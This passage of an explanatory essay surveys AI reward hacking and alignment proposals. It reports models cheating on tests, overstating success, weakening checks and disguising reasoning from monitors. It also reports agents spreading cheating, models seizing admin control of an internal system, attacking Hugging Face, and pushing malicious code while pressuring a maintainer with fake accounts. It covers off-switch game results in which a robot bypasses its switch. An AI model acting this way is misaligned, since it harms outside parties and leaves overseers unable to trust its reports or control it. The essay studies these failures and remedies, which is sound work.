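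METR knew of only one human tester who had cheated as the models did, even though testers could earn more money by scoring higher. The comparison is slightly unfair because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

o3 gained nothing by cheating, since METR's tests do not deliver any reward to the model. METR thinks that o3 learned to cheat during training, where it paid, and carried the habit over to tests that looked similar. This fits Turner's argument that reward builds habits, but it would also fit a model that had learned to care about scores.

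Newer models still cheat. According to Rogero, METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its task attempts in an early version of one test. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor examine Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a programming benchmark, and the auditor judged that 63% of the model's successes came from finding a known solution rather than working one out. In real coding conversations, the research organisation Transluce found many cases of models overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work, and it classed nearly 2% of the conversations as severe.

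These percentages do not form a trend, because each comes from different tasks and a different definition of cheating. Studies that compare models directly also have mixed results. Rogero cites three. In two, more capable models generally cheated more, though OpenAI's models were an exception in one and Anthropic's in the other. In the third, more capable models cheated less. The evidence is clearer that the methods of cheating have become more sophisticated.

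Cheating has also made capability harder to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs:

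| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The functional definition is not enough to choose between them, because the choice depends on whether the goal is a high score or the work the score was meant to measure. A cheating model may be very good at getting a high score but much less good at doing the work.

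METR found the behaviour partly reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring picked up incidents, so METR thinks the company would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR would worry more if later models appeared much better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports a possible complication. Apollo Research also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention that it was being tested. It may have noticed tests less often, or noticed them without saying so.

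### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when a model learns to cheat on coding tests during training. According to Rogero's summary, learning to cheat drastically increased other misbehaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Training on human feedback then removed the misbehaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested such a model only by chatting with it could wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

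Inoculation prompting, a stranger remedy, was more successful. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. The model may still cheat, but it is now following instructions, so training no longer rewards it for disobedience. Developers also find out where their tests are weak. Rogero cautions that researchers poorly understand why this works and have found gaps in it. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend combining it with other safeguards.

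METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also favours cheating that the monitor misses. OpenAI researchers saw this happen when they included a monitor of the model's written reasoning in the reward. Models could learn to disguise their reasoning and carry on cheating. METR suggests using monitors to find weaknesses in the tests, and then fixing the tests.

Models can also learn cheating from one another without further training. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating also carried over to new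 tasks.

Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop the other agents from cheating, which is hard to explain if they had only learned what the evaluator would accept and were calculating their chances of success. Seeing the cheat may have given them an idea they would not otherwise have considered, or made cheating seem normal in that team. In either case, a low rate of cheating among agents tested alone is weak evidence of how they will behave in a group. This is a serious gap in tests of single models, because companies increasingly use agents in groups.

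Some models have acted against people and organisations outside the test. Rogero reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests. For more than two months before this, models in training had exploited an internal OpenAI system to message one another, and they eventually gained administrative control of it. OpenAI did not notice until the system crashed. The company then removed the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued the training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

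A similar incident occurred in the same month during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The test conditions were unusually permissive, since the model had internet access and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic still called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

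The institute then replayed the scenario (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Häggström imagined the same combination in a Go program that knows killing is wrong but ignores that fact. A model can answer a moral question correctly without acting on the answer during a task, so tests that only ask such questions are a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

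The most encouraging result is that newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Better training may have changed how they treat outsiders, or they may have behaved better because they recognised the test. The lower attack rate is consistent with either explanation, and both could be partly true.

### Work that is easy or hard to score

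Training by reward works best where someone can check the result, so one would expect AI to improve faster at that kind of work. Only some AI safety research has results that can be checked. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents had to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

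This is strong evidence that AI can produce useful safety research, and it shows that optimising a metric can serve human values when the metric is good enough. But people had already identified the failures and worked out how to measure them. There is also the usual risk that a method lowers the score for deception without making a model equally honest in situations the score does not cover.

Models do much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it.

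With only 92 pairs, it is hard to compare the models with one another. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 attempts out of 20, so even the best model barely beat guessing, and the newer ones may not be worse. The gap between models and humans is more convincing. Still, agreement with experts is another proxy for good judgement, and experts can overlook a good unfamiliar idea.

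METR found a similar contrast in November 2026 between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models usually match or beat the skilled humans they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the time horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the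 attempt to test them on such tasks.

The gap may not last, since Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. But even a temporary gap could matter. METR pointed out in 2025 that progress on AI capabilities is easier to score than progress on safety. Measuring how fast a program runs is much easier than measuring whether a model would remain honest in an untested situation. If models also cheat wherever scoring is weak, AI could speed up work on capabilities while producing safety research that only looks good.

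### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

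The evidence for that worry is now strong. Models from several developers cheat, often even though they can say that users would object, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found that cheating can lead to deception and sabotage. It is less certain that this behaviour would lead to a takeover. In the Hugging Face and AI Security Institute incidents, the models were apparently trying to succeed at tests, not to gain lasting power over people. But they were willing to deceive or attack outsiders to do it, and a much more capable model might find that controlling people helps with almost any task.

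Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects that capability to take longer to arrive. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for the full automation of work. This forecast is less alarming than Christiano's, but it is about how fast AI will advance, so someone could accept it and still agree with Christiano about what training rewards. A 20% chance is also high for an event that developers do not yet know how to control. If Erdil is right, developers will probably have more time to find out whether newer models behave better or are only better at recognising tests.

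## Proposals for bringing human values into the definition or the design

Stuart Russell, whose textbook helped make the functional definition standard, thinks it suits people, who pursue their own objectives, better than machines, which pursue whatever objective someone gave them. That objective may differ from what anybody wants. In *If We Succeed*, Russell proposes building machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. The machines would learn about these objectives from people's choices, commands and requests, and from what people leave undone.

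Russell still treats intelligence as success at achieving goals, but he wants machines to pursue people's goals instead of their own. In his framework, which he calls an assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it.

### A machine that lets people switch it off

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. Their robot is designed to pursue the best outcome for the person but is uncertain whether a given action is good. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

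Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. Being switched off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. A person who judges perfectly would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot prefers to wait, even though it is fairly confident that the action is good, because the person would press the switch only if the action were bad.

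Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision 20% of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8, so the robot acts without permission. With these payoffs, it stops deferring once the person's error rate exceeds about 18%.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a person who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
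| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |

A robot that is certain what a person wants has nothing to learn from them, so even a small risk of human error gives it a reason to bypass its off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people make mistakes, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. The middle row of the table shows that some uncertainty may not be enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

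It is rather harsh to assume that a person errs 20% of the time however much is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who errs mainly when little is at stake, and who would therefore rarely allow a disaster. But they accept that a machine should sometimes ignore people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. A very capable machine might judge adults in the same way, and under the theory it should then act alone.

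Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no information about what people want is useless. Extra uncertainty also does more harm when the machine has more actions to choose from.

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the paper's example, an AI system has some code that would delete files for its user. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the AI knows which version the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

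| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs the older code without asking and requests permission only for the newer code. The AI therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and they share the same interests.

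If the AI could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. Partial communication is less reliable and can make the AI defer less. This matters because a very capable system may know far more than it can explain to the person who can switch it off.

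### Assistance games in practice

Solving assistance games exactly is usually impractical, because the machine has to plan for every goal the person might have. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) found a class of games that a machine can solve because the person's first action reveals the goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient ways for a person and an assistant to learn to work together over repeated rounds.

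*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the most impressive demonstration, an assistant trained to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plans, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ structures. The assistant learned from corrections. Once, when it had built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

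These results show that a machine can be useful without knowing its goal in advance. However, the players had a blueprint and the reward counted correctly placed blocks, and few human goals are so definite. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games allow uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. A judge torn between justice and mercy may have no hidden ranking to discover. A machine might still do the right thing by leaving the decision to the judge, but it would be treating the judge's answer as evidence of a preference the judge already had.

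Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots. A second language model, given the user's task, would judge whether the chatbot had completed it. The chatbot would then earn less reward for fooling the user, since the judge would not be fooled in the same way. But the judge's verdict would be another metric, and the chatbot might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Limiting how hard a system optimises

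Designers could also accept that the metric will be imperfect and optimise it less. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while a researcher there. A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation, and ranks them by the metric. It then picks at random from the best fraction, q, so with q = 0.1 it picks from the top 10%.

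A quantilizer with q = 0.1 discards nine-tenths of the ordinary actions and shares their probability among the rest, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as before. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of acting ordinarily, or 1/q times for any q.

Suppose an AI system has to make money on the stock market, 1 in 10,000 of the plans that human traders consider would crash the market, and those plans also make the most money:

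| How the system chooses | Chance that its plan crashes the market |
|---|---|
| At random from traders' ordinary plans | 0.01% |
| At random from the top 10% | 0.1% |
| At random from the top 1% | 1% |
| The highest-scoring plan | 100% |

The guarantee is attractive because nobody has to describe the harm in advance. The limit would hold even if the designer had forgotten about market crashes.

But *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how much the metric can undervalue an action. Without that limit, ordinary behaviour might be safe on average only because a few actions do enormous good that the metric misses, and a quantilizer could discard those actions and keep the harmful ones. If the metric can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only copying ordinary behaviour has a guarantee.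 In the forum post *When to use quantilization*, Carey suggests that this is the case for fully general, autonomous work because its consequences can reach so far.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed metrics. In all three, they did better than systems that maximised the metric. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce for ever. But imitating the human players worked somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the tasks, including the pinball game, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

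A related method has had modest success with robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into movements. The researchers chose randomly among 75 candidate actions, favouring those with high scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. The robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely without any selection, and the better settings raised this by about 8 or 9 percentage points. Choosing too randomly lost most of the gain, and no setting was best for every type of scoring error.

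Long tasks are harder for quantilizers. If a system with q = 0.1 makes ten decisions, each step can become ten times as likely, so a harmful sequence of ten steps can become up to ten billion times as likely. Ranking whole plans avoids this multiplication, but the designer needs a trustworthy range of complete plans.

*Embedded Agency* asks where such a range would come from. It also points out that lowering q may keep improving results until the system suddenly fails, and that a quantilizer has no special reason to limit the optimisation of systems it builds. MIRI answers that a quantilizer would rarely build an unrestricted maximiser, because doing so would be a bizarre action. That was more reassuring in 2015 than it is now, when training a program to maximise a score is ordinary work for a software engineer.

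Developers of language models already use a similar restriction, the penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues showed that very large scoring errors can defeat it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a different weakness. The original model imitates people, and in an unfamiliar situation a good imitator can't be sure what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions that no person would take. An agent can wait for an unfamiliar situation and then take one of those actions with little penalty. Adding training data reduces this problem only extremely slowly.

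The same problem would affect a quantilizer that relied on an imitator. If the imitator assigned a probability of 1 in 1,000 to something people would never do, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do it up to 10% of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. Their design has good theoretical guarantees, but they could not test it, and nobody can yet run it in full.

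### Understanding without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would rather build systems that don't pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and the other would answer questions by weighing what those theories predict.

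For example, suppose a doctor asks how likely a new drug is to damage a patient's liver. Under one theory, which has a probability of 50%, the risk is 2%. Under two others, with probabilities of 30% and 20%, the risk is 10% and 40%. The system would give the weighted average, 12%. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would give 2% and be dangerously overconfident.

LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio set up to build Scientist AI, holds that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world turns out. Heylighen argues that intelligence needs values to decide what is relevant, which seems to count against this. But a system could prefer to examine some theories before others without preferring that any of them be true, much as AlphaZero's preferences among positions don't concern the world outside the game.

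LawZero launched in June 2025 (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). On 2 July 2026 it released a mathematical framework for an AI that makes honest predictions without goals of its own (LawZero, 2026, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*). The framework advances the theory, but developers would still have to show that a trained network satisfies the theory's assumptions. The agents that learned to run to the right instead of reaching a coin show how hard it is to tell what training has produced.

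A more basic objection is that people can easily turn predictions into actions. A short program could use the system to find which of a thousand emails is most likely to persuade a customer to pay, then send that email and repeat the process. Together, the program and the predictor would pursue a goal even if the predictor alone did not. Cohen and colleagues similarly describe today's leading language models as agents made by applying reinforcement learning to purely predictive models. Predictions can also affect events by themselves. If a trusted system announced that a bank was likely to fail, customers might withdraw their money and make it fail.

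Scientist AI could still be useful as a guardrail, one of the uses its designers propose. It would estimate the probability that another AI's planned action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. It would have no goal that depended on the other system's success. But somebody would have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is too much, so the guardrail would need a statement of human values even though the predictor alone would not.

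### Testing for wisdom

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) proposes making AI wiser as well as more capable. It treats wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation alone can't solve. Some strategies, such as rules of thumb, deal directly with the problem. Others are metacognitive, meaning that they manage one's own thinking, and include recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's perspectives and noticing when a familiar method doesn't suit the situation. Johnson and colleagues think that AI is particularly weak at metacognition, and that improving it would make systems more reliable in new situations, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer.

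The UK AI Security Institute's test supports part of this because, when researchers asked separately, Claude Mythos 5 often recognised that its attack would be harmful. A habit of checking for harm during the task might have helped.

Practical wisdom requires more than metacognition, because it includes judging which ends are worth pursuing. A skilled fraudster knows the limits of his knowledge, sees things from his victim's perspective and changes his approach when it isn't working. Aristotle would call him clever but not practically wise, because his ends are bad.

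Some metacognitive abilities are easy to measure. If a system assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets only 70 right, it is overconfident. Dilemmas have no answer key, so people or other AI systems would have to rate the responses for wisdom, perhaps by looking for humility and attention to other points of view. Training on those ratings would make them a proxy for wisdom, and a model could learn to add "I may be wrong" and "others may see this differently" to every answer, just as models have learned to write longer answers when reward models scored length highly.

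Testers could make this harder by observing what a system does. They might leave out a crucial fact and see whether the system asks for it before acting, or give it an instruction that would harm someone the user hasn't mentioned. But a system that recognised the test might behave well only during the test. Wisdom scores are probably more useful for finding foolish systems than as a training target or as proof that a system is wise.

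### Training on written principles

AI companies already try to teach models values by writing them down. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution mostly explains its reasons instead of listing rules, so that a model can apply those reasons to cases nobody foresaw. It also absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

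The January constitution asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it is confident in its own judgement. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot defers only when it calculates that deferring will produce a better result. If training succeeds, Claude would still accept being switched off by someone it expects to be wrong 20% of the time.

Developers can also use written principles to produce the scores used in training. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. An AI system then uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices become a reward signal. A principle such as "be honest" can apply to far more situations than a list of examples, but the model still learns from another system's judgement of which answers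 are honest.

There is good evidence that text can change what a model does. Højmark and colleagues' invented documents about a grader's preferences strongly affected how often o3 broke a promise, and the success of inoculation prompting suggests that wording also affects what a model learns from rewards. The evidence is less encouraging about the model's motives. A model might follow a constitution because it expects graders to reward that, and stop when it thinks nobody is grading.

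As of 2026, written principles are not enough to keep models honest. Anthropic asks its models to be honest, but Claude Mythos 5 still deceived a stranger and Claude Opus 4.6 still tried to cheat on tests. Both happened under unusual conditions, and nobody knows how the models would have behaved without training on principles. Written principles seem to improve behaviour more reliably in ordinary conversation than in long tasks where breaking them leads to a higher score.

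### Whose values

All these proposals require someone to decide which values count. Even a perfect assistant has to choose when the people it serves disagree. A patient may want comfort, the patient's family may want more time, and an insurer may want a cheaper treatment. Learning more about what each of them wants will not determine how to combine their preferences. Russell lists this among the open problems of assistance games, along with what to do about people who want to harm others.

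People's preferences also change, and Russell asks whether a machine should serve the ones someone has today, those they will have years later, or some average. A machine that aims to satisfy preferences might gradually shape them into ones that are easier to satisfy. It would then score well by its own standard, and the person might be pleased with it.

A small number of companies now make most of these decisions. Olah's remark that religion and philosophy have a part in them came in a speech about *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. The Pope signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the rights of workers and the duties of employers (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The choice of date suggests that he sees AI partly as a question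 about economic power. On that view, good values inside a machine would not be enough if a few people owned the machine and chose its values.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a secular argument for sharing the decision. They describe intelligence, like health, as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Anyone who defines it therefore takes a position on what is worth doing. They particularly want the people most likely to suffer from AI to have a say in what developers build and whether they build it at all.

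A small experiment shows that the public can help write a model's principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained one model on the resulting document and another on the company's own principles. The two were about equally capable, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias. However, the participants all came from one country, and the company still decided how to use their votes in training. Majority voting can also overlook a minority that bears most of the harm, so a public process needs some protection for people who lose the vote.

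Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also question whether machines should adopt whatever goals people give them. They imagine machines that could disagree about final goals and help people work out which are worth pursuing. Such a machine might refuse to help a client who wants only to ruin his brother. This can be compatible with Russell's aim of keeping machines under human control, because a machine can decline a task without stopping anyone from switching it off or replacing it. Anthropic's constitution similarly allows Claude to refuse work it finds wrong but not to resist oversight by deception or sabotage. People therefore keep final control, even when the machine was right to refuse their goals.
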